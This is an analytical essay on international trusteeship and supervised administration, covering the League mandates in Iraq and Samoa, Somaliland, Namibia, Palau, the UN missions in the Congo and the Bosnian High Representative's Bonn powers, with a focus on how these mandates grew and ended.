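Britain announced in 1929 that it would propose Iraq for League membership in 1932, which would end the mandate. Nobody had defined what "able to stand alone" meant, so in 1931 the Mandates Commission wrote a test. To pass, Iraq needed a settled government that could run essential services, keep the peace throughout the country and defend its independence. It also needed adequate finances and courts that gave everyone equal justice.

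In theory the Commission judged whether Iraq met these conditions, but it had never visited the country and depended on British evidence. Kurds and Assyrians, two minorities in the north, had petitioned it because they feared rule from Baghdad without British protection. The British High Commissioner assured the commissioners that Iraq was fit and that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unfit.

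Pedersen told Shenk that the Commission was also reluctant because it doubted that Iraq would be truly independent while British-dominated companies still controlled its oil and the Royal Air Force its airfields. France and Italy agreed once they were sure of their share of the oil. Iraqi nationalists helped Britain make its case because they saw that no other kind of independence was on offer.

Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932, and ten months later its army massacred hundreds of Assyrian villagers. History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State* describes how the treaty that accompanied independence let Britain keep its bases, and how the Iraqi army, unable to stop foreign forces from acting as they pleased, became a tool of repression at home. The general who had commanded the operation against the Assyrians seized power in 1936, and Britain invaded after another coup in 1941.

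The Commission's handling of Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed under a class C mandate, suggests that its decisions had little to do with how high it set the standard for independence. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that Samoa had a representative structure, a working economy and near-universal literacy, and could clearly have governed itself. About 90 percent of Samoan men signed petitions asking for self-government. The Commission decided that agitators had misled a simple people. It condemned the movement's leader, the trader Olaf Nelson, and New Zealand banished him. Pedersen attributes this largely to race. The verdicts on Iraq and Samoa also matched what each trustee wanted, since Britain wanted to leave Iraq and New Zealand wanted to stay in Samoa.

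### Somaliland: a date fixed in advance

Italy lost its colonies in the Second World War, and the victors could not agree what to do with them. They passed the question to the UN General Assembly, which decided in 1949 that Italian Somaliland would become independent ten years after the Assembly approved a trusteeship agreement. Italy would run the territory until then, although the main Somali nationalist party had campaigned against the Italians' return. An advisory council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines, based in Mogadishu, monitored Italy's administration.

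Italy's trusteeship over Somaliland had a fixed end date, which the other territories lacked. The General Assembly had asked for a separate account of each territory's progress towards self-government, but according to the United Nations it did not ask for one on Somaliland, because the trusteeship agreement had already settled the matter. Governing badly would not give Italy more time, since the whole agreement lapsed on a date that Italy could not change on its own. Britain, by contrast, could have kept Iraq simply by not proposing it for League membership.

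The independence date changed only once, when Somalis and Italians asked to finish early and the Assembly agreed. The territory became independent on 1 July 1960, five months ahead of schedule. The neighbouring British protectorate had become independent five days before so that the two could unite. However, Italy was an unusually weak trustee, which made the deadline easier to enforce. It had renounced its claim to the colony in the peace treaty, was spending money on a territory it could not keep, and until 1955 was waiting for admission to the UN.

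A fixed deadline leaves some work unfinished. Italy and Ethiopia never agreed on the border, and Somalia fought Ethiopia over the region beyond it in 1964 and again in 1977. But the new republic held competitive elections, and in 1967 its president lost one and left office peacefully. The army took over in 1969 under Siad Barre, whose fall in 1991 led to the UN missions in Mogadishu. It is hard to say whether ten more years of Italian rule would have prevented the wars or the coup. Somalia took no test before independence and went nine years without a military coup, compared with four years for Iraq, which had passed one.

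In December 1960 the General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. The declaration more or less abolished readiness as a condition for ending foreign rule in colonies and trust territories.

### South West Africa: a trustee that would not leave

South Africa had treated its class C mandate over South West Africa as a step towards annexation. After the League dissolved in April 1946, it asked the UN General Assembly for permission to annex the territory, and the Assembly refused. Every other power that still held a mandate either placed its territory under the new trusteeship system or was preparing to give it up, but South Africa did neither. It soon stopped sending reports, arguing that the body entitled to receive them no longer existed.

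The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, whether the trusteeship chapter applied to South West Africa and who could change the territory's status, among other things (International Court of Justice, 1949). In July 1950 the court answered that South Africa did not have to put the territory under trusteeship, but that the mandate was still in force and the General Assembly had taken over the League's job of supervising it. South Africa could not change the territory's status without the UN's consent. South Africa had wanted to keep its powers under the mandate without the duties, but the judges pointed out that if the mandate had lapsed with the League, South Africa's right to govern would have lapsed too.

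The court's opinion was advisory, not binding, and South Africa ignored it. Ethiopia and Liberia therefore sued in 1960. As former members of the League, they relied on a clause in the mandate that allowed any member to take a dispute about it to court. They argued that apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, violated the duty to promote the inhabitants' welfare. In 1962 the court accepted the case by eight votes to seven. By 1966 one judge had died, another was ill and a third was not sitting, and the remaining judges split seven to seven. On the president's casting vote, the court rejected the case without ruling on apartheid. It held that only the League could have enforced South Africa's duty to the inhabitants, and that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest of their own in how they were treated.

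On 27 October 1966 the General Assembly ended the mandate by 114 votes to two, though neither the Covenant nor the mandate mentioned any power to do this. According to the International Court of Justice's overview of the case that followed, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa*, the Security Council called on South Africa to withdraw in 1969 and declared its presence illegal in January 1970. The Council then asked the court what this meant for other countries.

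In June 1971 the International Court of Justice (1971) held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to leave Namibia immediately, and by eleven to four that other states had to treat its presence there as illegal. The court reasoned that a party may end an agreement that the other side has seriously broken, even if the agreement does not mention this right. The UN, as overseer, thus gained the power to dismiss a mandate holder through interpretation, much as interveners gain powers. The court read the law well, but South Africa stayed for another nineteen years.

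South Africa left Namibia mostly because of military and economic pressure. SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, had been fighting since 1966, and by the late 1980s South Africa was also fighting Cuban and Angolan troops in Angola while sanctions hurt its economy. In December 1988 it agreed to withdraw from Namibia as part of a deal under which the Cubans would leave Angola. The rulings had a slower effect. Because hardly any government would recognise South Africa's claim, it never annexed the territory outright, and an election it held there without the UN in 1978 brought it no recognition. When South Africa was ready to leave, the Security Council already had a plan, which it had approved ten years earlier.

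Under that plan, the UN Transition Assistance Group (UNTAG) had twelve months from 1 April 1989 to supervise an election in Namibia. South Africa's Administrator-General kept executive authority and ran the election, but Martti Ahtisaari, the Finnish diplomat who headed UNTAG, had to be satisfied at each stage that the process was fair. UNTAG's police could monitor the South African-run force and report on it but could not arrest anyone. Unlike UNTAG, the later UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor governed those territories.

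The arrangement nearly failed on its first day. SWAPO fighters appeared in the north, and most of UNTAG's troops had not yet arrived, partly because governments had spent months arguing over the mission's size and cost. UNTAG was there to supervise South Africa, but Ahtisaari let South African units leave their bases to deal with the fighters, and more than 300 of the fighters died. The process recovered, and UNTAG got the draft election law changed and pressed South Africa until it disbanded a notorious counterinsurgency unit. About 97 percent of registered voters took part in November, SWAPO won, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, within the twelve months. UNTAG then left. It had a short list of tasks, an end date and an elected government to hand over to, and South Africa had already decided to leave.

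### Did supervision restrain the trustees?

Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that trustees did not, as a rule, govern mandates any better than colonies. Supervision instead moved arguments about colonial rule into an international forum. The Allies had expected to use the League to show the world how well they governed, but when Syrians or Samoans rebelled, the League had to investigate, and their grievances became known around the world. She told Shenk that trustees learned they could win militarily but lose diplomatically, and that "staying on" was not worth it. Times Higher Education's review of her book, *The Guardians*, highlights her claim that oversight made imperial government "more burdensome".

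Other scholars think the system did more for the rulers. William Bain, in *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), objects to trusteeship itself because it treats adults as wards. He does not think that governing people kindly makes up for denying them the right to govern themselves, so better reports and more visits would not answer his objection. Ralph Wilde, in *International Territorial Administration* (2008), traces the claim that local people could not yet govern themselves from colonial rule through the mandates to the UN administrations of the 1990s. Even Pedersen's evidence can support this reading. *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, a review of her book in The Nation, reads it as showing that the League helped to prolong colonialism.

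Comparing trust territories with ordinary colonies, which had no comparable supervision, gives a rough test of whether supervision hastened independence. French-run Togo and Cameroon became independent in 1960, but so did nearly all of France's other colonies south of the Sahara. Tanganyika became independent in 1961 and the neighbouring colony of Kenya in 1963. This suggests that supervision brought independence forward by little, if at all, unless it also weakened colonial rule elsewhere. Pedersen believes it did, and the comparison cannot rule this out.

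The critics seem right about life under the system. Samoans and Cameroonians sent enormous numbers of petitions and got very little, while their rulers could cite international approval. Pedersen is more persuasive about why some trustees found it unpleasant to stay. But shame worked only on governments that cared about international opinion and had little to lose by leaving. Britain gave up its mandate over Iraq readily because it kept the airfields and the oil. South Africa believed it had a great deal to lose, and it resisted fifty years of criticism before the war made it leave South West Africa.

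### Palau and the end of trusteeship

The last trustee was the United States, which had taken the Pacific islands of Micronesia from Japan. It held them as a "strategic area", which under the UN Charter put the Security Council in charge instead of the General Assembly. The United States could therefore veto any change in its own supervision. It tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands until 1958, despite the islanders' 1954 petition to the Trusteeship Council.

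Most of the islands had left the trusteeship system by 1990, but Palau had adopted a constitution that banned nuclear weapons unless 75 percent of voters agreed to them. The United States offered independence under a compact of free association that would give it military rights in Palau and conflicted with the ban. Palauans voted on the compact repeatedly in the 1980s, and each time it won a majority but fell short of 75 percent. In 1992 they lowered the threshold to a simple majority, and a year later the compact passed with 68 percent, according to *Palau Compact implementation urged*. The Trusteeship Council, which had sent observers, declared that the people had freely exercised their right to self-determination. The vote was certainly free, but the United States, as trustee, had set the terms on which Palau could leave the system.

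Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later. The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* states that the Council had already dropped its duty to meet every year and would now meet only when needed. World leaders agreed in 2005 that the UN should delete the Council from the Charter, but this requires an amendment, and none has passed. The Council still elects officers. The United Nations' *Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (2025) dates its most recent recorded session to 12 December 2025, when France and Britain took the two posts unopposed. The chair noted a letter from the Marshall Islands, proposed to consult its delegation about the request, and adjourned.

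## The United Nations in the Congo, 1960-64 and since 1999

Belgium ran the Congo as an ordinary colony, outside the trusteeship system, and gave it independence on 30 June 1960 with about five months' notice. The new army of about 25,000 men still had only Belgian officers, and its soldiers mutinied within a week. Belgium then sent in troops without the Congolese government's permission, saying it had to protect its citizens. On 11 July Moïse Tshombe declared the mineral-rich province of Katanga independent, with Belgian support.

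The UN has since sent two missions to the country. The first fought a small war and left after four years. The second, which is still there, began in 1999 with authorization for ninety liaison officers.

### ONUC: from assistance to ending a secession

President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba asked the UN for help on 12 July 1960. Two days later the Security Council called on Belgium to withdraw and authorised Hammarskjöld to give the Congolese government military assistance until that government judged its own forces able to do their job. The mission, known by its French initials as ONUC, therefore had an exit condition but no end date. More than 10,000 troops arrived within weeks. The case for sending them was strong, because Kasavubu and Lumumba had also written to Moscow, and the likely alternative was a contest between Belgian and Soviet forces.

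Lumumba expected the UN troops to end the secession. Hammarskjöld refused because one of his principles of peacekeeping was to stay out of a host country's internal affairs. On 9 August the Council agreed that the force would not "be used to influence the outcome of any internal conflict, constitutional or otherwise". Lumumba broke with Hammarskjöld and accepted Soviet aircraft and trucks for an offensive of his own. Belgium's combat troops had left by early September, though many Belgian officers and advisers stayed on in Katanga.

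On 5 September Kasavubu and Lumumba each announced the other's dismissal. Andrew Cordier, the American temporarily in charge of the mission, closed the airports and the capital's radio station to prevent fighting. Both measures applied equally to the two men, but Kasavubu could broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river, while Lumumba could neither speak to the country nor fly in loyal troops. Cordier's attempt to keep the peace therefore helped to decide who governed. The Congo also now had two governments, so no single government could judge whether the condition for the mission's departure had been met.

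Not intervening also had consequences. The army's chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, seized power on 14 September. UN soldiers guarded Lumumba's house, but he slipped out in November and Mobutu's men caught him. The UN troops nearby had orders not to interfere. In January 1961 his captors flew him to Katanga, where soldiers under Belgian officers shot him.

By the time the news came out in February, four rival authorities had their own troops, and several had foreign backers. On 21 February the Council urged the UN to take all appropriate measures to prevent civil war, including "the use of force, if necessary, in the last resort", and called for foreign officers, political advisers and mercenaries to leave. The argument for allowing force was that the old rule had just failed in public. UN soldiers had watched a prime minister being taken to his death, and under the same rule they might soon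 have had to watch a war between armies supplied by the superpowers.

The Council had not said whom the UN could use force against. That question became easier to answer in August, when the Congolese parliament met under UN protection and chose a government led by Cyrille Adoula. Once there was a single recognised government, helping it no longer looked like choosing between claimants. UN troops rounded up foreign officers in Katanga later that month, and on 13 September they tried to seize key points in its capital, Elisabethville. Conor Cruise O'Brien, the UN's representative there, wrongly announced that the secession was over. The fighting went badly, and a few days later Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash on his way to negotiate a ceasefire with Tshombe. Historians still disagree about how much of the operation Hammarskjöld had approved.

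On 24 November 1961 the Council condemned the secession, declared its full support for the central government and authorised "vigorous action", including force, to arrest and deport the mercenaries. The resolution ended the rule against taking sides, but it still did not permit an attack on the secession itself. U Thant, Hammarskjöld's successor, accepted that limit and relied instead on the mission's right to move freely. In December 1962, after Katanga's gendarmes had fired on UN positions for several days, UN troops invoked that right to advance and took one town after another. Tshombe gave up the secession in January 1963.

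Leaving Katanga alone would have deprived the Congo of much of its revenue and probably brought down Adoula's government. Congolese troops were already trying to invade the province, and tens of thousands of Baluba, a people whom Tshombe's forces had persecuted, were sheltering in a UN camp at Elisabethville. On the other hand, UN troops killed civilians in the city, and many people in southern Katanga had wanted independence. The decision to use force may well have been right, but ONUC settled exactly the kind of constitutional dispute that the Council had promised it would not influence. It reached that point through three resolutions and some generous interpretations of them.

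### Why ONUC left

ONUC had nearly 20,000 troops at its peak and cost about $10 million a month, more than the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly divided the bill among the members. The Soviet Union, which thought the mission served the West, refused to pay, and so did France. Both denied that the Assembly could oblige them to pay.

The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of ONUC, and of an earlier force in the Sinai, were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter requires members to share. On 20 July 1962 the court answered yes by nine votes to five. It found that "expenses" covers more than administrative costs. It also held that the Security Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, so the Assembly could pay for peace operations too. Only the Council can order enforcement action against a state, but the judges did not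 consider either force to be enforcement action.

The court also held that when the UN does something appropriate to one of its stated purposes, it is presumed to have acted within its powers. It added that each UN organ must decide, at least in the first place, how far its own powers go. Since one of the UN's purposes is to maintain international peace, this presumption rules out very little. The court thus provided a legal argument for reading a peacekeeper's powers broadly, rather than holding ONUC to its original task.

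The two governments still did not pay. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the Assembly, and by late 1964 the Soviet Union had fallen that far behind. The Assembly went through almost its whole session without voting, to avoid enforcing the penalty. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on enforcement and said it reserved the same right to refuse to pay.

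The refusals mattered because the Assembly funded the mission for only months at a time. ONUC's resolutions had no end date, so on paper it would have continued until the Council stopped it, and any permanent member could have vetoed that decision. In practice, the mission would end if the Assembly stopped renewing its funds. In February 1963 Thant reported that most of the mission's tasks were done, and he planned to withdraw the force by the end of the year. Adoula asked for a smaller force to stay six months longer. The Assembly provided money until 30 June 1964, and the last troops left that day, though the Council had never voted to end the mission.

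Thant could call the work finished because two of the tasks added in 1961 had visible ends. Katanga had rejoined the country, and most of the mercenaries had gone. The original task, an army able to keep order, was far from complete when he withdrew the troops, and rebellions were already spreading. In August rebels captured Stanleyville, the main city of the north-east, and Tshombe, who had returned as the whole country's prime minister, hired mercenaries to fight them. Belgian paratroopers landed from American aircraft in November. Mobutu took power again in 1965 and kept it for thirty-two years. ONUC's departure shows that even a mission that has used a great deal of force can end, but tens of thousands of people died in the rebellions, and a UN force might have saved some of them.

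### MONUC: from observers to protectors

Mobutu fell in 1997. A second war began the next year and drew in the armies of Rwanda, Uganda, Angola, Zimbabwe and others. The governments involved signed a ceasefire at Lusaka in July 1999, and the Council sent liaison officers and then a mission, MONUC, to observe it. The table below lists the main steps after that and the number of personnel the Council authorized.

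| Date | Ceiling | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 90 liaison officers | Contact with the parties to the ceasefire |
| February 2000 | 5,537 military | Observers and guards, who may protect civilians in imminent danger |
| July 2003 | 10,800 military | All necessary means in Ituri and, where the mission thinks it is able, in the Kivus |
| October 2004 | 16,700, including police | More troops for the east, and help with the political transition |
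| May 2010 | 19,815 military | New name, with "stabilization" added to it |
| March 2013 | 19,815 military, including a brigade of 3,069 | Offensive operations to "neutralize" armed groups |
| December 2025 | 11,500 military | Support for a new ceasefire in the east |

The largest change to MONUC's mandate came early, in February 2000, when the Council cautiously allowed the mission to protect civilians near its infantry battalions, as far as it judged this to be within its capabilities. The change made good sense, since few diplomats wanted to defend a rule that required armed soldiers to ignore a nearby massacre.

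In practice the restrictions allowed the mission not to act. In May 2002 rebels killed scores of people in Kisangani, and UN troops in the city did not intervene. A year later militias killed hundreds in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, where a few hundred Uruguayan soldiers could protect little beyond their own compound and the airport. The European Union had to send a French-led force for the summer. In June 2004 mutinous soldiers took the city of Bukavu, again with UN troops present, and crowds attacked UN buildings in several cities. The Council sent thousands more troops after Bunia and Bukavu, and after Bunia it also broadened the mission's permission to use force.

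Each of these decisions is hard to object to on its own. Holding the mission to observation would have meant more towns like Bunia. But because the duty to protect civilians depended on the mission's capability, it expanded as the mission grew. MONUC could plausibly say that a distant village was beyond its reach when it had 5,000 soldiers, but with 17,000 it had to explain why it had not gone there. Protection also has no clear end point, as the earlier operation had in Katanga's surrender, because some civilians in eastern Congo are always in danger.

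### Building a state

The obvious way for the UN to leave was to hand over protection to a capable Congolese state. The main warring parties shared the ministries in a transitional government that took office in 2003, and the transition needed an agreed way to end. MONUC carried ballots and officials around a country the size of Western Europe, and in 2006 Congolese voters took part in their first competitive national elections for more than four decades. Without this help the vote would probably have failed, and the parties still had armies they could have used to resume fighting.

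President Joseph Kabila, who won that election, asked the UN in 2010 to leave by the middle of 2011. The Council instead agreed to withdraw up to 2,000 soldiers and renamed the mission MONUSCO from 1 July 2010. The mission says the new name reflected the new phase the country had entered. It kept the power to use all necessary means to protect civilians, and it took on the task of supporting the government's stabilisation and peacebuilding efforts.

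The UN Secretary-General's *United Nations Organization Stabilization Mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) shows how far this kind of work can spread. In the one winter it covers, the mission built three police stations in Ituri, began a prisoners' ward at a hospital in Beni, installed electronic systems for tracking court cases and started a three-month computer course for 120 women in the army and police. Each project is useful, and most address a real obstacle to leaving, since soldiers cannot hand over to police who have no station. But the work also makes the mission part of the state it is supposed to leave behind. MONUSCO advises, equips and trains but does not govern, so its mandate grew without executive authority of the kind the UN took on in Kosovo in 1999.

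### The Force Intervention Brigade

In November 2012 the M23, a rebel group with Rwandan support, captured Goma, the largest city in the east. About 1,500 UN soldiers were there and did not stop the rebels, who left after eleven days. The defeat embarrassed the UN, which had roughly 17,000 troops in the country, while the M23 had a few thousand fighters at most.

On 28 March 2013 the Council created an intervention brigade of three infantry battalions with artillery and special forces, drawn from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi. It could attack armed groups to "neutralize" them without waiting for them to threaten anyone. Supporters argued that protecting villages one by one was hopeless while the groups that attacked them remained intact. Early results supported this argument. The brigade fought beside the Congolese army and helped defeat the M23 by November, although improvements in the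 army and foreign governments' cuts in aid to Rwanda also contributed.

The brigade was much less successful afterwards. A planned joint offensive in 2015 against the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu militia, stalled when the Congolese government gave the command to generals whom the UN suspected of abuses. Dozens of other armed groups survived, and the M23 took up arms again in late 2021.

The UN Security Council had approved the brigade for one year, "on an exceptional basis" and without creating a precedent. It repeated this wording in *Resolution 2808* (2025), which extended the brigade into a fourteenth year. In that resolution, the Council reaffirms that peacekeepers are impartial and use force only to defend themselves and their mandate, but it also tells the brigade to carry out "targeted offensive operations". These positions are consistent if attacking a militia counts as defending the mandate,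 but then the limit on force applies only to operations the Council has not approved.

Taking the offensive also gave the mission enemies. According to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), the M23 and its allies accuse MONUSCO of joining the government's military coalition, and have called it a belligerent, and even a defeated one. The accusation is self-serving but has some basis, since the mission does conduct operations with one party to the war.

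### Asked to go, then asked to stay

By 2022 many people in the east saw that the killing had continued through the mission's two decades there. Dozens died in protests against it that July. In September 2023 President Félix Tshisekedi told the UN General Assembly that the withdrawal should speed up. In November his government and the UN agreed on a plan for the mission to leave province by province. MONUSCO completed the first stage in June 2024, when it left South Kivu.

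The M23, with the Rwandan army fighting beside it, took Goma in January 2025 and Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, in February. Bukavu fell eight months after the peacekeepers had left, but their absence probably does not explain much, because Goma fell with peacekeepers still in it. On 12 May the government and the UN jointly told the Council that the withdrawal had paused. Under Resolution 2808, further steps will follow "when conditions permit", which replaces the timetable with a condition that nobody has defined.

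The Council's members disagreed about what the mission should do in the meantime. The United States had helped broker a peace agreement between Congo and Rwanda, and Qatar was mediating between Congo and the M23. According to Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025), Washington wanted ceasefire monitoring to be one of MONUSCO's priorities. China and Russia objected that the mission should not serve anyone else's peace process, and blocked a draft three times. The compromise authorised the monitoring but did not list it as a priority. An American proposal to exempt the M23 from the brigade's attacks, as long as it negotiated in good faith, was not adopted.

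China and Russia also obtained a limit on territory. MONUSCO may work only in North Kivu and Ituri, except that it may return to South Kivu to monitor the ceasefire once it decides that the situation allows this and tells the Council in writing. The mission itself judges when the exception applies, but what it may do there is much clearer. In a joint press release with ICGLR (2026), the regional organisation whose monitors the mission supports, its acting head stressed that the mandate in South Kivu did not include protecting civilians. The Council had again authorised a presence without that duty, twenty-six years after it first let observers' guards protect people nearby. This keeps the task small, but UN personnel may again have to watch an attack they have no mandate to stop.

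The M23 has also limited what the UN mission can do, even though the mission is authorised to attack armed groups. The M23 blocked trucks carrying the mission's fuel from entering Goma until 17 December 2025 and restricted patrols in the territory it holds. The UN Secretary-General reported that in March 2026 the mission was still sheltering 36 people in its Goma bases and negotiating for their safe passage.

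### Fewer soldiers, the same mandate

Money became scarce again in 2025 because members, above all the United States, had not paid their peacekeeping bills in full. eNCA's *UN Security Council votes to extend DR Congo mission by one year* lists MONUSCO among the missions the Trump administration endorsed while trying to cut UN spending on deployments, but the mission still had to shrink. By March 2026 it had sent home 1,550 soldiers as well as police and military experts, reducing its uniformed personnel by 23.4 percent. It then had 7,879 troops, against a ceiling of 11,500. It also closed bases and lost some of the surveillance that had warned it of attacks.

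A shortage of money helped to end ONUC but has not ended MONUSCO. The Assembly could stop funding ONUC once Thant had declared its work largely done, whereas the Council has kept renewing all of MONUSCO's major tasks and left the mission to attempt them with fewer people. The people who depend on it have suffered as a result. In January 2026 about 3,000 civilians fleeing fighting took refuge in its base at Fataki, in Ituri, and its patrols guarded some 18,000 people during a harvest. Over the same winter it recorded 468 civilian deaths in Ituri and North Kivu, probably an undercount. If the mission withdrew completely, people like those at Fataki would depend for protection on the Congolese army, which some of them had accused of abusing them.

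The Institute for Security Studies' *MONUSCO's rigid mandate hinders civilian protection in eastern DRC* (2026) attributes the mission's weak response to operational constraints and regional tensions. Observers had by then documented more than 7,000 deaths in a year in the three eastern provinces. The paper's title suggests loosening the mandate, which might help in South Kivu, where the mandate forbids the mission to protect civilians. In Ituri and North Kivu, the Security Council has already authorised all necessary measures, so a broader mandate would probably add little without more troops and access to M23 territory.

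France proposed in March 2026 to adjust the mission's role in the ceasefire. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), members could not agree, and China and Russia argued that the conditions were not yet in place. Congo joined the Council for a two-year term in January, so it now votes on the mission in its own territory, which Somalia's representative could not do in 1993. Al-Monitor's *Ceasefire monitors deploy in eastern Congo under Qatari peace deal* (2026) reported that monitors deployed in August, and MONUSCO helped with their logistics. By late September, allAfrica noted, the government that had demanded a faster withdrawal in 2023 had changed its position.

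At the start of December 2026, Resolution 2808 was the latest renewal of MONUSCO's mandate, which lapses on 20 December unless the Council renews it. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, recommended in August that peace operations concentrate on essential tasks. His list is much shorter than MONUSCO's and omits prisons and computer courses, but it includes protecting civilians.

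## Bosnia: a coordinator who gained power to make law

The High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina began with far less power than either UN mission in the Congo. He had no soldiers and could not give orders to anyone outside his own staff. Within four years, the High Representative had imposed laws and dismissed an elected president, although nobody had amended the treaty that created the post. The post still exists thirty-one years after the war ended.

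The war of 1992-95 between Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats killed about 100,000 people. The agreement that ended it, reached in Dayton, Ohio, kept Bosnia as one country but divided it into two entities, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. According to Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), each entity has its own executive and legislature, and the two share a three-member presidency and a two-chamber parliament. Each of the three peoples can block decisions in these institutions. Serb leaders had fought to leave Bosnia and many Croat leaders had wanted a state of their own, so they had little reason to make the shared institutions work.

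### The power to interpret Annex 10

A NATO-led force of about 60,000 troops dealt with the armies, and the High Representative handled the civilian side. The Office of the High Representative (OHR) publishes his mandate, *Annex 10*, which is only a few pages long. In it, the parties ask for someone "to facilitate the Parties' own efforts" and to coordinate the many foreign agencies arriving in the country. He was to monitor how the parties carried out the agreement, stay in touch with them, attend donors' meetings and write reports. He had to respect the agencies' autonomy and had no authority over the NATO force. The annex does not mention making laws or removing officials.

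Article V of Annex 10, a single sentence, makes the High Representative the "final authority in theater" on interpreting the annex. Annex 10 sets out his own mandate, so the clause let him decide what that mandate meant. The power doesn't extend to the rest of the Dayton agreement, which includes Bosnia's constitution. It may have seemed harmless in 1995, since somebody had to settle arguments about which agency did what. The phrase "in theater" suggests that somebody outside Bosnia could overrule him, but it doesn't specify who. The annex also has no end date, exit condition or procedure for dismissing him.

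The UN Security Council reaffirmed this interpretive authority in June 1997, when it agreed to the appointment of the Spanish diplomat Carlos Westendorp. Under its resolution, he could give his interpretation in a dispute, make recommendations and publish them. He had the final word on what the text meant but could not yet give orders.

### The Bonn conference

Six months later the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that supports the agreement, met in Bonn. Its Steering Board of major powers gives the High Representative political guidance, though Annex 10 mentions neither the Council nor the Board. Westendorp had asked for more power, and in OHR's *Statement to the Media* (1997), issued during the meeting, he welcomed the conference's support for "his demands for a stronger interpretation" of Article V.

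The High Representative gained this power near the end of a very long document, the Peace Implementation Council's *PIC Bonn Conclusions*. The members welcome his intention to use his final authority over interpretation to "facilitate the resolution of difficulties by making binding decisions, as he judges necessary". Most of this wording comes from two clauses in Annex 10. Under one, he is to facilitate the resolution of difficulties as he judges necessary. Under the other, he has final authority over interpretation. The conclusions join the two clauses and add "by making binding decisions".

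He could make such decisions on three subjects. He could set the time, place and chair of meetings of the common institutions. If the parties could not agree, he could take interim measures that stayed in force until the presidency or the Council of Ministers adopted a decision consistent with the peace agreement. He could also take "other measures" to carry out the agreement and keep the institutions running smoothly, including action against officials who missed meetings without good cause or whom he found in violation of their commitments. The last category has no obvious limit, and it let him both accuse officials and rule on the accusations.

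The members of the Peace Implementation Council only welcomed how the High Representative intended to use an authority that he supposedly already had. They did not grant him what became known as the Bonn powers, although Security Council Report and many others write that they did. OHR's *Statement to the Media* on the day after the conference described his existing mandate as "strengthened to enable binding arbitration". The mandate did not need strengthening if he had always had the power. If he had not, the conference could not give it to him by welcoming his plans, because only the five parties that had signed the treaty could change it.

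Westendorp later admitted that the method "was not very legal", according to BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), an advocacy paper against the powers. The paper also quotes the lawyer Matthew Parish, who considered them contrary to the spirit and text of Annex 10. Defenders can point out that the Security Council reaffirmed Westendorp's authority in June 1998 and this time included binding decisions of the kind described in Bonn. As with the arrest of Aideed's men in Somalia, the Council presented a new power as an old one. The Council's approval is a better legal basis than the Bonn reading of Annex 10, but it came after Westendorp had been using the power for six months.

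The governments in Bonn set deadlines for Bosnian politicians and made clear that they expected the High Representative to act if the politicians missed them, so they were not simply giving in to an ambitious official. The deadline for a citizenship law was 15 December 1997. Parliament missed it, and he imposed the law on 16 December, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*.

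### How High Representatives used the powers

The table gives some of the best-known decisions.

| High Representative | In office | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Bildt | 1995-97 | Coordination and persuasion, before Bonn |
| Carlos Westendorp | 1997-99 | Citizenship law, national flag, common licence plates; removed the president of Republika Srpska |
| Wolfgang Petritsch | 1999-2002 | Property laws, state border police, state court; removed 22 officials in one day, and later the Croat member of the presidency |
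| Paddy Ashdown | 2002-06 | A new statute for the city of Mostar; removed about 60 Serb officials in one day, and later the Croat member of the presidency |
| Christian Schwarz-Schilling | 2006-07 | An order against domestic review of his office's decisions |
| Miroslav Lajčák | 2007-09 | New voting rules for the Council of Ministers |
| Valentin Inzko | 2009-21 | A criminal ban on denying genocide |
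| Christian Schmidt | 2021-26 | New election rules; a criminal offence of defying the High Representative |

High Representatives issued about 30 decisions in 1998, about 90 in 1999 and more than 150 in 2004, the peak. Ashdown, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, issued more than 400 in less than four years. High Representatives have issued more than 900 since Bonn. Well over a hundred of these imposed or amended laws, and others removed or suspended nearly 200 officials. The total somewhat overstates how much OHR governed, because it includes minor amendments and decisions lifting earlier bans.

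Most of the early decisions dealt with things a country can hardly do without. Bosnia needed a flag for the 1998 Winter Olympics, but its politicians could not agree on one, so Westendorp chose it. Drivers had been afraid to cross between the entities because their licence plates showed where they came from. The new plates did not identify a town and used only letters that look the same in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

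Later decisions went much further into ordinary government, including the courts, taxation and the running of public companies. The imposed laws were officially interim, but the standard wording kept them in force until parliament adopted them without amendment. This procedure let parliament take over responsibility for a law but not change it.

Removals from office also increased. In June 2004 Ashdown dismissed about sixty Serb politicians and officials because Republika Srpska had failed to arrest people wanted for war crimes, above all its wartime leader Radovan Karadžić. The High Representative usually also banned those he dismissed from all public office, and often from party posts, for as long as he saw fit.

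Police, courts and officials mostly obeyed the High Representative, but when they did not, he had to ask NATO for help. In April 2001 Petritsch sent auditors into a bank in Mostar that he suspected of financing a Croat breakaway government. A crowd drove the auditors out, and they got the records only after soldiers returned with armoured vehicles. NATO had no duty to take orders from him, so his need for its help was a real limit on his power, though NATO governments usually wanted what he wanted.

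### No appeal

The people the High Representative dismissed had nowhere to appeal. Bosnia's Constitutional Court had ruled in 2000 that it could review the laws he imposed, because he was standing in for parliament when he made them. It could strike down a law whose content was unconstitutional, but it would not examine whether he had the power to impose it.

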